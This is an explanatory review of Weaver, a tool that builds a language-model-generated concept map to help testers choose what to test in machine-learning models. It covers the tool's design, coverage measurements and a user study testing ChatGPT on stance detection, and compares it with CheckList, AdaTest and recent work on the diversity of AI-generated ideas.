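# Weaver: using a language model's knowledge to decide what to test in an AI model

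## The problem: choosing what to test

Weaver is an open-source tool that helps people decide what to test in an AI model. Six researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it, and *Beyond Testers' Biases* (Yang, Rustogi and colleagues, 2023) describes its design and evaluation. A tester enters a phrase that sums up the model's task, such as "online toxicity". Weaver gets related phrases, called concepts, from a large language model and shows a varied selection of them as ideas for tests.

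### What an average score leaves out

Developers usually judge a machine-learned model by its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of examples with known answers. The score is an average, so each kind of input counts only as much as its share of the set. For example, social media platforms use toxicity detectors to flag or remove harmful posts. If one in a hundred posts in the benchmark is harmful because it spreads misinformation, a detector that misses all such posts loses only one percentage point. If the benchmark contains no such posts, missing them doesn't affect the score.

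The gap can be large. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested a version of the language model BERT that labels text as positive or negative and scores 92.7% on a standard benchmark. It mislabelled 74% of their test sentences in which a negation comes some way before the praise it cancels, such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great".

Model testing means checking how a trained model behaves on specific kinds of input, beyond its average score, and a tester has to choose those kinds. In Yang and colleagues' example of a toxicity detector, a tester writes racist posts to see whether the detector catches them, then rewords a few posts to see whether its classifications change. But a tester who has never seen misinformation used to spread toxicity may well never write a test for it, and the results of the other tests won't show that one is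 missing.

### Requirements, and why models lack them

In ordinary software engineering, people decide much of what to test earlier, when they write down requirements. A requirement is a statement of what a system, or here a model, should do in some kind of situation, and people can write tests from it. Finding out what the requirements are is a separate task called requirements elicitation, which engineers usually do by hand, through interviews, focus groups, prototypes and reading documents.

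The V-model, a standard diagram of the development process, shows how tests depend on this work. Its left arm goes down from requirements analysis to the design of the overall architecture and then the detailed design of components, with coding at the bottom. On the right arm, going up, single components are tested against the detailed design, components working together against the architecture, and the whole system against the requirements. Ideally, every test traces back to a requirement and every requirement has a test. Testers then have a list to work through and can see which requirements are untested.

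Machine-learned models rarely come with such a list. Kästner (2025), a member of the Weaver team, explains why in his textbook *Machine Learning in Production* by comparing two pieces of software. One computes the date that follows a given date. A programmer can specify it in a few lines, and a single wrong date is a bug. The other detects cancer in radiology images, and nobody can write down a rule for which outputs are correct. If someone could, there would be little need for machine learning. Instead, the developers have a goal and labelled examples, and they accept that the model will sometimes be wrong.

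Yang and colleagues also cite earlier research in which machine learning teams often understood their requirements poorly and documented them badly. People can fix this problem, even though they can't fully specify toxicity. For example, a team can write down that the detector should catch abuse that takes the form of false rumours. Weaver is meant to help people find partial requirements like this.

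Kästner takes the comparison further in a 2020 blog essay titled *Machine Learning Is Requirements Engineering*. *Machine Learning in Production* bases the argument on the distinction between verification, which is checking whether a program meets its specification, and validation, which is checking whether the program or its specification meets the customer's need. A date function can pass every test and still be useless to a customer who wanted the Hebrew calendar. Requirements engineers work on validation by inferring a specification that fits the need from what users tell them and from legal and safety constraints. Training a model is the same type of inference, with data in place of interviews. One can even regard the trained model as the specification, since turning it into running software is mostly routine, and the remaining question is whether it fits the need. A developer then worries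 about whether the training data was representative, much as a requirements engineer worries about whether the interviews reached everyone concerned.

Kästner acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect, because people can read a written specification and object to it, whereas most trained models are very hard to interpret. Tests of particular behaviours partly make up for this, because writing each one means stating something the model should have learnt, which supplies part of the missing specification. If that is right, choosing what to test is a form of requirements engineering, and testers could use that field's existing methods.

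### The 2022 paper on capabilities

Five of the six Weaver authors had already tried to build on such fragments in *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022). That paper defines a capability (a requirement, in the terms used above) as, roughly, a fine-grained specification of behaviour that people expect from a model. For example, a pedestrian detector for cars should recognise people in wheelchairs and cope with extreme weather. A tester can collect pictures of people in wheelchairs to check the first capability, and alter sunny pictures to look rainy to check the second. Every model makes some mistakes, so one error does not show that a model lacks a capability, and the tester measures a failure rate instead.

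The paper includes a small experiment on whether such tests provide information that the average score doesn't. The team trained 100 sentiment models on Amazon reviews of household goods, varying only the random seed. All 100 were about equally accurate on household goods, but accuracy varied from model to model on ten other product categories, including films. The team then tried to predict those differences, first from accuracy on household goods alone and then with the results of eight capability tests added. The added results significantly improved the fit for five of the ten categories. Randomly chosen subsets of the data gave no comparable improvement.

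Five out of ten is encouraging but not decisive, partly because of how the team chose its capabilities and test sentences. They took all eight capabilities from an existing study of sentiment analysis and selected the sentences by keyword, because other methods were too laborious. For one of the negation tests, they searched for "not" and "n't", which matched 51.6% of the data, so the test set closely resembled the benchmark it was supposed to improve on.

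Yang and colleagues ended that paper with nine research questions. The first three are about how to identify capabilities. RQ1 is how to support the discovery and reuse of domain knowledge, and when to automate it. RQ2 is how people and AI could work together more efficiently to analyse errors. RQ3 is what process would help both experts and non-experts. Weaver, which came a year later, is probably best read as an attempt to answer RQ1 and RQ3.

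### CheckList and AdaTest

By then testers had good tools for the next step, writing the tests. CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the 2020 paper that reported the negation failures, organizes tests in a grid. Its rows are ten linguistic capabilities, such as negation, synonyms, robustness to typing errors and the order of events, and its columns are three types of test. The first type uses simple examples with known answers. The second makes a change that should not affect the output, such as swapping one city for another in a complaint about an airline. The third makes a change that should move the output in a known direction. For example, if the tester adds "You are lame" to the complaint, the model should not rate it as more positive. Testers can produce many examples at once by filling in sentence templates. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList created more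 than twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

Yang and colleagues write that earlier work dealt with how to write tests, not which tests to write. This is slightly unfair to CheckList, since Ribeiro and colleagues say it guides users in what to test and offer ten capabilities as a starting point. But nearly all ten are properties of language in general. Someone using them to test a toxicity detector would think of misspelt insults, and probably of racism, because fairness is on the list. The list wouldn't lead them to misinformation, because connecting that with toxicity takes knowledge of online abuse. Ribeiro and colleagues leave users to add such topics themselves.

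Two years later, *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) presented AdaTest, which uses a language model to write most of the tests. In each round, AdaTest gives GPT-3 several existing tests on a topic, seven by default, as a pattern to continue. It tends to put the tests that come closest to exposing a failure at the end, where they influence the output most. GPT-3 typically produces between 25 and 150 new candidates. AdaTest runs these on the model under test and shows the tester the most likely failures. The ones the tester accepts go into the next round.

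AdaTest moves step by step towards inputs on which the model fails. One tester began with "This is not good", which a sentiment classifier correctly rated as having no chance of being positive. Three suggestions later the tester reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the classifier labelled positive with 94% confidence. Experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList.

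That figure measures speed within a topic. Ribeiro and Lundberg assigned the topics and supplied four sample tests for each, so their participants never had to decide where to look. AdaTest helps somewhat with that decision. A tester who opens a topic called "Sensitive" and sees suggestions about race and immigration can make a subtopic of each, and the language model can also propose subtopics. But the new topics come from existing tests.

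### Searching near known failures

Ribeiro and Lundberg call this process hill climbing, after a family of search methods that only ever move to a better neighbouring point. Such a search stops at the nearest peak, even if there is a higher one elsewhere. Yang and colleagues think most model testing works this way, with or without AdaTest. People start from what they happen to know and have worked on before, find a problem, look for more of the same close by, and neglect the rest of the space. Yang and colleagues call this narrowing testers' bias, and they later looked for it in a controlled study.

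This diagnosis rests on a distinction between two ways of finding requirements. Bottom-up elicitation derives them from errors or examples already seen. For instance, a tester notices that the cancer model makes mistakes on images with dark artefacts from a certain scanner, and writes a requirement that it should ignore them. Top-down elicitation derives requirements from an understanding of the task and its domain, before anyone looks at errors. A tester might start by asking how abuse spreads online.

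According to *Machine Learning in Production*, developers mostly work bottom-up. Yang and colleagues object that this is reactive. A dataset can only reveal errors on the kinds of input it contains, and for many new uses of language models no dataset exists yet. But bottom-up work has the advantage that each requirement starts from a failure that really occurred. With a top-down idea, a developer can spend an hour testing and find that the model handles it well.

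*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence on the diagnosis. It extends AdaTest into AdaTest++, which lets testers make requests to the language model in their own words, displays their topics as a tree and offers a menu of ready-made prompts. Six practitioners from a technology company each used AdaTest++ for half an hour. Three tested a commercial sentiment classifier for bias against social groups, and three looked for false answers from a question-answering bot that ran on GPT-3. Together they created 27 topics, of which only 2 overlapped.

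The number is weaker evidence than it seems that each of the six people saw only a small part of the whole. Nobody testing the classifier had much reason to create "Model cannot do Math", a topic from the bot task, so it only makes sense to compare the three people on the same task. The researchers had also given the classifier group 13 topics to start from. Participants created only three to six topics each on average in half an hour, and they might have overlapped a good deal more if they'd had a whole afternoon. What they did first is better evidence. One wrote simple maths questions for the bot because a children's maths textbook was sitting nearby. Another thought of the questions they usually put to a search engine, and asked for the best restaurant in Seattle.

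The same paper, however, shows that some experienced testers already worked top-down as well as bottom-up. Before the practitioners' sessions, Rastogi and colleagues watched six researchers test a sentiment classifier. Each had more than seven years' experience of studying the societal impact of algorithms. One saw the classifier label "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive and guessed that a cheerful first half misleads it, which is bottom-up reasoning. The same expert also worked top-down, drawing on published research about how badly models handle negation. Two of the six worked top-down by asking the language model for lists, one of controversial topics on Reddit and the other of ethnicities.

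Rastogi and colleagues turned the experts' strategies into five prompt templates. With the last one, T5, users request a list of the different types of tests in a domain, so that they can reach topics "that they may not be able to think of on their own". This is very close to Weaver's purpose, so the basic idea of asking a language model what to test is not unique to Weaver. But T5 is one option in a drop-down menu, and it helps only testers who already suspect that their own list is too short. In Weaver, exploring topics is the main activity, and the tool queries the language model about many aspects of the task, including what motivates it and how people do it. In the toxicity example, "spreading misinformation" appears as a way people commit online toxicity.

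## How Weaver builds its concept map, and how much the map covers

A tester starts Weaver by typing a phrase called the seed concept. The name of the task often works, but testers sometimes have to reword it to get useful results. Weaver then sends a language model a series of questions about the seed and stores the answers as a map of linked concepts.

### Questions about the seed

Weaver's questions follow the relations in ConceptNet, a public database of general knowledge in which labelled links connect everyday concepts. A label might record that one thing is a type of another, or what people use it for. Yang and colleagues took 25 of these relations and wrote a question template for each. With "online toxicity" as the seed, the template for types becomes "List some types of online toxicity." Other templates ask for "motivations behind" the concept, its consequences, ways to do it, and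 "things, entities, or people against" it. (The paper's appendix lists 26 templates, including a catch-all for related concepts.)

Weaver takes only its relations from ConceptNet. The language model generates the concepts, because a ready-made database would limit testers to the subjects it contains. Yang and colleagues preferred ConceptNet's relations to those of databases such as Wikidata, which tend to suit particular domains. Because ConceptNet's relations are so general, some questions make little sense for a given seed. For example, one template asks for the materials of a concept, which works better for a physical object than for online toxicity. Testers can specify their own relations instead.

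The published version of Weaver sends its questions to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI language model. Weaver first generates two layers of the map and adds more as the tester explores. The second layer holds concepts linked to those in the first. A default map has about 500 concepts and took 30 seconds on average to generate on the team's workstation.

Phrases further from the seed can lose their connection with the task. "Trolling", for example, can mean provoking people online or a way of fishing, so a language model asked only where trolling could appear might list lakes. Weaver therefore puts a sentence about the parent concept before the question, such as "trolling is a type of online toxicity", and instructs the model to pay attention to it. This clarifies ambiguous words and helps keep later answers on task.

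### Choosing which concepts to show

Few testers would read through 500 concepts, so Weaver shows ten at first. If it chose the ten most relevant, someone testing a toxicity detector might get ten kinds of insult. If it chose the ten that differ most from one another, some would have little to do with toxicity. Weaver's rule balances these aims by looking for the set of k concepts with the highest score:

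score = sum of the distances between all pairs in the set + α × sum of the relevances in the set

Here k starts at 10 and grows as the tester expands the map. The positive constant α (alpha) sets how much relevance counts compared with distance. Yang and colleagues don't report the value they used.

Weaver measures distance using SentenceBERT, a model that converts a phrase into a list of numbers called an embedding. An embedding is like an arrow, and phrases with similar meanings have arrows that point in similar directions. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two arrows, so it is 0 when they point the same way and grows as the angle widens.

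To measure relevance, Weaver puts each concept into a template sentence, such as "spreading misinformation often occurs in the context of online toxicity", and calculates the sentence's perplexity under GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so a low value suggests that the two concepts belong together. This measure is rough because perplexity also depends on how common the words are, so a relevant concept with an unusual name may score worse than a vague one with a familiar name.

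Checking every possible set would take too long, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 concepts from 100. Weaver uses a shortcut called greedy peeling, which starts with all the candidates. For each candidate, it adds the distances to all the others plus α times the candidate's relevance, and it removes the one with the lowest total. It recalculates the totals without that candidate and repeats until k remain. The result isn't always the best possible set, but the method is fast.

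As an invented example, let k = 2 and α = 2, with four candidates: racist insults (A), racial slurs (B), spreading misinformation (C) and keyboards (D). A and B are almost the same idea, so the distance between them is 0.1. C is 0.6 from both A and B. D is 0.8 from both A and B, and 0.7 from C.

| Candidate | Relevance | Total with all four | Total without D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: racist insults | 0.9 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
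| B: racial slurs | 0.8 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| C: spreading misinformation | 0.7 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| D: keyboards | 0.1 | 2.5 | – |

The total for keyboards is 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 2 × 0.1 = 2.5. This is the lowest of the four, so Weaver removes keyboards first, even though they are the most distinct candidate. It removes racial slurs next, with a total of 0.1 + 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.3, because they are nearly the same as racist insults and slightly less relevant. That leaves racist insults and misinformation, the highest-scoring of the six possible pairs, at 3.8. Ranking by relevance alone would have put racist insults and racial slurs on the screen.

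The outcome depends on α. In this example, the best pair would be racist insults and keyboards if α were below a third, and racist insults and racial slurs if α were above 5. The same α gives relevance less weight in a larger set, because the number of distances grows faster than the number of relevances. Ten concepts have 45 distances between them but only ten relevances.

### What the tester does with the map

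Weaver displays the chosen concepts as a tree that starts from the seed. Each concept has a label for its relation to the one above it, such as "done via" for "spreading misinformation". Testers can expand a concept to see the concepts below it, or ask for more suggestions on any concept. A new query to the language model takes about eight seconds, but Weaver can shorten the wait by generating the next level in the background. Testers can also reword or delete concepts, and add their own when they know something about the task that the map lacks.

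A concept in the tree may suggest a requirement, but the tester has to decide what the model should do. The instructions in malusamayo's *Weaver*, the tool's code repository on GitHub, give one example of a requirement: a toxicity detector should be able to detect toxicity against disabled people.

When testers find a promising concept, they can mark it for later or click it to start testing. Clicking it opens the concept in a panel beside the tree, where a rebuilt version of AdaTest suggests test inputs. Testers who already have data can instead pick examples relevant to the concept.

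### How complete the maps are

No selection rule can choose a concept that is missing from the map. To check whether the maps included the important concepts, Yang and colleagues generated maps for four tasks and compared each with a reference list of concepts that people had already connected with the task.

For the first task, detecting hateful memes, the list came from a user study in *Model Sketching* (Lam, Ma and colleagues, 2023), which asked 17 machine learning practitioners to sketch models that decide which memes a social media site should remove. For the second, detecting pedestrians in images, the list came from *A multi-level semantic web for hard-to-specify domain concept, Pedestrian* (Barzamini and colleagues, 2022), which used a partly automated method to outline what "pedestrian" covers. Barzamini and colleagues also showed that such an outline can be useful. When they added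 images of wheelchairs, which a training dataset lacked, a detector trained on the expanded dataset was more accurate.

The other two tasks are stance detection on feminism and on climate change, which means classifying a text as for, against or neutral towards the topic. Their reference lists combine the concepts that participants in the Weaver team's user study identified without using Weaver.

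| Task | Source of the reference list | Reference concepts | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful memes | Earlier user study | 101 | 93.1% | 88% |
| Pedestrians | Existing documents | 146 | 91.8% | 74% |
| Stance on feminism | Participants without Weaver | 145 | 86.9% | 84% |
| Stance on climate change | Participants without Weaver | 185 | 91.4% | 76% |
| All four | | 577 | 90.6% | 80.5% |

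Recall is the share of concepts in the reference list that also appear in the map. Overall, the map covers 523 of the 577 concepts. Because people word the same idea differently, the team counted a concept as covered if the map contained the exact phrase or if a person judged that it matched one of the ten most similar concepts in the map. Two team members independently judged a sample of 50 concepts, and their agreement had a kappa of 69.4%, where 0% means agreement no better than chance and 100% means perfect agreement.

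That is reasonably reliable, but the procedure is lenient. A map of 500 concepts will often contain something close to a given reference concept, and the people who built the tool judged the matches. The team also reports no comparison with a simpler method, such as one long request for things to test, so the figures don't show how much the 25 relations contribute.

The maps mainly missed two types of concepts. Some were very specific, such as "old photo" in the meme task, where the map had only "photo". The tester might find these by expanding the tree. Others combined two ideas, such as fossil fuel use in developing countries. The map usually contained both ideas, but the tester has to think of combining them. A tree of separate phrases gives little help with that, and the combinations they think of will again depend on what they already know.

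Precision is the share of links in the map that are valid. The team checked 50 randomly sampled links per task and accepted 161 of the 200 (80.5%). With samples this small, the differences between tasks could be chance. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found a similar error rate in *GPTKB v1.5*, a map of facts. They started from one entity, the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and repeatedly queried OpenAI's GPT-4.1 about the new names that came up until they had 100 million statements. In a sample of 1,000, 75.5% were true.

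An error rate of a fifth does little harm in Weaver, because a tester can skip a bad suggestion in a second or two. Precision also doesn't measure whether a concept is worth testing. For example, it may be true that online toxicity involves keyboards, but that doesn't help a tester decide what to test.

### What high recall can show

The reference lists contain only what people had already thought of or documented. In the stance tasks, each participant worked on one of the two subjects without Weaver, so each list combines the ideas of about ten people. One tester is unlikely to think of all 185 concepts for climate change, so a map that contains nine in ten of them gives someone working alone most of what the others would have raised.

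Recall can't show whether the map covers concepts that nobody raised. If ten people test a toxicity detector and none of them thinks of misinformation, it won't be on their list, and a map without it could still score 100%. The stance lists have another weakness, because the participants who supplied them had AdaTest's suggestions on screen. A language model may therefore have influenced the lists that the team used to evaluate another language model's output.

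The figures also describe the whole map, but a tester initially sees ten of its concepts. How many of the rest they reach depends on the selection rule and their patience, and the coverage measurement doesn't test either.

Language models can cover most of a list of software requirements while producing a narrow range of ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?*, Quattrocchi, Pasquale and colleagues (2025) had ten language models play analysts who interview a customer about software for a summer camp and then write user stories, which are one-sentence requirements from a user's point of view. They compared the results with 53 reference stories and with the stories of 30 students who had done the same exercise. The language models' stories covered 58% to 96% of the reference list, depending on the model, while the students' covered 53%. But the students' lists varied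 more, with an average diversity of 98.6% between two students' lists, which means they had almost nothing in common, compared with 44% to 75% between runs of the same language model.

Both results should be read with some caution. Another copy of the language model played the customer and had the reference stories, so the analysts could learn much of the list by asking. The students all interviewed a person playing the customer who had the same 53 stories, so a diversity of nearly 99% probably reflects differences in wording as well as in ideas. Still, Quattrocchi and colleagues conclude that a high score against a list of standard requirements may come from staying close to familiar patterns, and this conclusion matters for Weaver.

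### Newer language models

All the language models in the Weaver measurements date from 2023 or earlier. The team tried one alternative to text-davinci-003, a compressed version of Meta's llama-2-13b-chat, whose weights anyone can download. On the climate task, the map built with the Llama model reached 83% recall, compared with 91% for text-davinci-003. So the method doesn't depend on one company's model, although the choice of model makes some difference. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* announced that text-davinci-003 would be retired on January 4, 2024, so nobody can now repeat the main measurement exactly. No one appears to have published a re-run with a model from 2025 or 2026.

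The closest recent test, *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026), concerns facts about named things such as people, places and events. A benchmark made of fixed questions can only measure the knowledge its designers chose to ask about, a problem Giordano and Razniewski call availability bias. They instead asked 20 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list everything they knew about each of 500 subjects, and checked the answers against Wikipedia and other web pages. What the models listed was mostly right, with precision as high as 92.8%, but they left out a great deal, with no model's recall above 35%.

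These figures don't contradict Weaver's 90.6%, because the two studies measured recall differently. Giordano and Razniewski made a single request per subject and compared the answer with about 110 facts on average, many of them presumably obscure. Weaver makes many requests and has about 500 concepts to match against a list of 101 to 185. Giordano and Razniewski's results suggest that recall depends heavily on how the model is asked. When they restricted the models to a fixed list of relations, precision rose but recall fell, and removing the list restored much of the lost recall. Weaver also uses a fixed list, of 25 relations. It may reduce recall less, because Weaver asks about each relation separately and includes a catch-all, but a re-run should compare it with an open question.

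Another concern is that language models may all offer the same ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that a single model tends to repeat itself on open-ended requests and that different models give very similar answers. If this holds for test ideas, colleagues who each use Weaver will explore much the same map, and switching to another language model will add little.

The evidence for this is disputed, however. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined the Hivemind paper's main example, in which answers to a request for a metaphor about time reportedly fall into two clusters, and found no such pattern. They also found that changing the prompt reliably makes answers more diverse, though they leave open whether the overall effect is real. Weaver's many differently worded questions may help for the same reason, but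 Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

### Domains where the map is likely to fail

Yang and colleagues expect Weaver to give poor guidance when the language model lacks knowledge of the domain, which is most likely when the task is highly specialised, very new or dependent on confidential information. A newer language model might help with the first two, but it won't help a company whose requirements depend on unpublished internal rules unless someone supplies those rules. The four tasks used to measure coverage concern feminism, climate change, pedestrians and hateful memes, which people have written about at length in public, so the recall figures probably overstate what a tester in a specialised field would get.

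The team also warns that language models have biases and sometimes produce false statements, so testers should interpret the map carefully when the stakes are high. If the model under test is also a language model, as it was in the user study, and both models learnt from similar text, the map may leave out the subjects that the tested model handles badly. Yang and colleagues note that the map could come from other sources, such as documents, experts or a crowd of contributors, and the rest of the tool would work the same way.

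## The controlled study with 20 testers

Yang and colleagues ran an experiment with 20 graduate students to find out whether testers who have the concept map consider more, and more varied, things to test. Each student tested ChatGPT on two subjects, one with Weaver and one without. Of the students, 70% had worked on machine learning for more than three years, and 60% were working on a project that involved language processing.

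### Testing ChatGPT on stance detection

ChatGPT's task was stance detection. A text's stance can differ from its tone. For example, "It's shameful that women still earn less than men for the same work" sounds negative, but most people would label it as supporting feminism.

The two topics were feminism and climate change. ChatGPT was used zero-shot, meaning that its prompt described the task without solved examples. The prompt told it to classify a sentence's stance as "favor", "against" or "none" and to reply with the label only. For climate change, the prompt asked about the stance on combating it, since hardly anyone is in favour of climate change itself. The team had also looked at models others had trained for stance detection, but those failed even simple tests.

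Each student came for 90 minutes. After instructions and a practice round with Weaver, they spent 25 minutes testing the model on each subject and 5 minutes naming concepts worth testing later. The team chose this split after a pilot study in which writing tests for a concept took longer than finding an interesting one, and used the last five minutes as a substitute for a longer session.

In the half hour without Weaver, students had the same interface, but the tree contained only the concepts they typed in themselves. The comparison is fairly demanding because AdaTest, which uses a language model, suggested test inputs in both conditions, so students lost only Weaver's concepts. The team divided the students into four groups to cover every combination of which condition and which subject came first. Neither the order nor the subject had much effect on how many concepts students found.

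Each student worked under both conditions, so the result doesn't depend on one group being more able or motivated than the other. Yang and colleagues still list prior knowledge of the subject, gender and motivation as factors they couldn't fully control. Prior knowledge is probably the most important, since a student may know much more about one subject than the other. They also warn that the results may not apply to tasks that need a different amount of domain knowledge, to other ways of writing tests, or to practitioners unlike these students.

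### More concepts, in more areas

Students identified 57.6% more concepts with Weaver than without it. If Weaver had no effect, a difference this large would occur less than 1% of the time (p < 0.01). The effect size (generalised eta squared) was 0.307, which is large by the usual conventions. It means that whether students had Weaver accounts for roughly 31% of the variation in the number of concepts they identified.

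The number of concepts is a weak measure on its own, however, because adding a concept takes less effort with Weaver. A student with the map can click on a phrase, while a student without it has to think of the phrase and type it. Yang and colleagues don't discuss this difference, but a later experiment suggests it could matter a lot.

In that experiment, described in *Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* (2025), 75 people spent ten minutes listing ways to reduce food waste. About half could request ideas from GPT-3.5 and copy them into their lists. The lists made with GPT-3.5 had a median of 7 ideas in 5 categories, compared with 5 ideas in 3 categories for people working alone. But when the researchers counted only the ideas people had thought of themselves, those with GPT-3.5 had fewer (4 against 5), and the number of categories didn't differ significantly. Their lists were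 longer because they copied suggestions, although several participants said the suggestions had inspired them.

If the same is true of Weaver, its users gained a longer list without becoming more imaginative. A tester needs good things to test, and it hardly matters who thought of them, so this isn't a serious objection to the tool. It would be more of a problem if students selected concepts they would never bother to test, since selecting a concept in the last five minutes didn't commit them to testing it.

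To measure variety, the team grouped similar concepts into clusters and counted how many clusters each student reached. In their example, "rising sea level" and "sea surface temperature increase" should count as the same area, and "waste management" as a different one. They pooled all the concepts that the 20 students selected or typed and measured the distances between them with SentenceBERT, the embedding model that Weaver uses to choose suggestions. They then used hierarchical clustering, which starts with each concept in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until the distance between them exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 0.7 gave 41 clusters for feminism and 46 for climate change, averaging 6.1 concepts per cluster. The team found these clusters reasonably distinct but don't report whether other thresholds give the same result.

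Students reached 47.7% more clusters with Weaver (p < 0.01, generalised eta squared = 0.408). The number of concepts rose by more than this, so on average students reached slightly fewer clusters per concept with Weaver. That would happen even if the suggestions were very varied, because as a list grows, new concepts more often fall into clusters the student has already reached.

For a fairer comparison between lists of the same length, the team plotted the number of clusters reached as each list grew. Students with Weaver kept reaching new clusters, while students without it increasingly returned to ones they had already reached, mostly refining earlier concepts, so the gap widened. This is the best evidence in the study, because the ease of clicking on a suggestion can't explain why lists made with Weaver covered more areas than equally long lists made without it.

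Part of this result might arise because Weaver and the score both rely on SentenceBERT, though. Weaver selects concepts that SentenceBERT rates as far apart, and the clusters consist of concepts it rates as close together, so even a student who clicked on suggestions at random would probably reach many clusters. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the clusters may not match people's own judgement of which concepts are similar, but they don't mention the shared measure. They left out of the clustering any concepts that nobody had selected, so that the map wouldn't determine the clusters, but this doesn't solve the problem.

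The food-waste researchers used a safer method, in which an assistant sorted the ideas into categories from an earlier study without knowing which condition each idea came from. Sorting the stance concepts the same way would show how much of the 47.7% remains. Much of it probably would, since SentenceBERT's distances do reflect differences in meaning, but nobody has checked.

The students were mostly positive about Weaver. In a survey afterwards, 80% agreed that it helped them test the model more holistically and 76% that it helped them find more diverse bugs. (76% of 20 isn't a whole number, so some students presumably didn't answer the second question.) One wrote that the map "gives ideas beyond what I had in mind". These answers add only a little to the evidence from the counts, because the students could tell which version the researchers had built and every statement they rated was worded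 in its favour.

### The same number of failing tests

Weaver did not help students find more failures. They found about 11 failing tests in 25 minutes with or without the map.

According to the paper's abstract, participants collectively found more than 200 failing tests. This total is not evidence that Weaver gave them an advantage. Eleven failures from each of 20 students would make 220, so the total may well cover only the sessions with Weaver. If so, the sessions without it produced a similar number.

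Yang and colleagues argue that finding failures is largely independent of exploring concepts, because each concept takes time to test no matter how many a student has. They expect that over a longer period testers with Weaver would find more bugs, while the others would run out of concepts. This is plausible, since the plots show that students without Weaver were already finding fewer new areas within half an hour. But the team didn't measure it, and the prediction depends on concepts from the map exposing failures as often as the ones testers think of themselves. If testers begin with subjects where they expect trouble, and the model handles most of the map's other suggestions well, testing the extra concepts would find fewer bugs for the same effort.

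The same number of failures could still be more useful if they came from more areas. A developer would learn more about ChatGPT from eleven failures in eight clusters than from eleven in three. Most students believed that Weaver led them to failures in more areas. The team could have checked this by counting the clusters that contained failing tests, but they report results only for the clusters that contained concepts.

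Whether a test fails also depends on the tester's opinion. Suppose ChatGPT labels "I believe in equal rights, but I'd never call myself a feminist" as against feminism. One tester might accept that because the writer rejects the name, while another might call it an error because the writer supports the main aim. Yang and colleagues noticed that students struggled with such decisions, and the researchers accepted whatever label each student gave. This probably matters little for the comparison, since the same person judged the outputs in both conditions. But a second student might have dismissed some of the 11 failures, since each reflects only one student's judgment.

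So testers' own views influence both what they choose to test and which outputs they call wrong, and Weaver helps only with the first. Yang and colleagues suggest that several stakeholders may need to discuss what the model should do, and that breaking testing down into requirements might make that discussion easier. In the example, the stakeholders could agree on a rule for people who share a movement's aims but reject its name, and then apply it to every such sentence.

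### Violence, STEM and anchoring

Yang and colleagues also conclude that Weaver reduces testers' bias. Their evidence is that students chose different concepts when they had the map. On feminism, students with Weaver explored violence much more than those without it, but they rarely explored STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), which students without Weaver chose more often. The map seems to have drawn attention to a neglected subject, but also away from STEM.

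Yang and colleagues explain the STEM result as anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first information people receive. Students who saw a screen of suggestions may have worked from those and added fewer ideas of their own. The team describes this as a bias that Weaver introduces. They conclude that people and the map complement each other, and that later tools should help testers draw on their own knowledge while they explore.

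A more favourable interpretation is that the shift away from women in STEM corrected a bias in the testers. Graduate students with a technical background are likely to know about the position of women in STEM from their own departments, so without Weaver they may have given the subject too much attention. The study can't show which interpretation is right, because nobody rated how important the concepts were. Whether a tester should spend ten minutes on violence or on STEM depends on which of them ChatGPT handles badly and how much harm the errors would do. The team asked students in the survey whether Weaver helped them find more important bugs, but its discussion of the results cites only the answers about diversity and holistic testing. The data show that Weaver changed what students paid attention to, but not that it made them less biased.

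If anchoring is the cause, testers could avoid some of it by spending a few minutes writing down their own concepts before they open the map. Recent research suggests that this would be worthwhile. Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, compared 240 people's unusual uses for a brick with answers from 66 language models. The people's ideas were more spread out, and many lay in areas that the models rarely reached. Human judges also gave slightly higher originality ratings to people whose ideas were further from the models' answers. Thinking of uses for a brick is very different from choosing tests, and an original idea isn't necessarily important. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that ideas missing from the map are poor.

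A larger map would help somewhat. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) had language models invent products for college students. As the number of ideas grew from 100 to 1,000, their range widened until it almost matched that of people's ideas, but the models still had difficulty reaching some areas that people had explored.

### Do testers become more alike?

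Anchoring could also narrow the range of things a team tests, even if each member tests a wider range than before, because everyone starts from much the same map. The user study doesn't settle this, since Yang and colleagues report how many clusters each student reached but not how many the students on the same subject reached between them.

Experiments on other tasks give mixed results. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) analysed short essays by 247 people who wrote alone, with one AI assistant (GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6), or with both assistants in different roles. For an argumentative essay, for instance, one assistant raised counterarguments and the other commented on logic and evidence. The researchers extracted each essay's main points and used SentenceBERT to measure how similar they were across writers. Average similarity was 0.735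 for people who wrote alone and 0.748 for those with one assistant, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.033). With two assistants it was 0.737, almost the same as for writing alone. This suggests that varied sources could keep writers' ideas from becoming more alike, although the difference between one assistant and two was not quite significant (p = 0.065).

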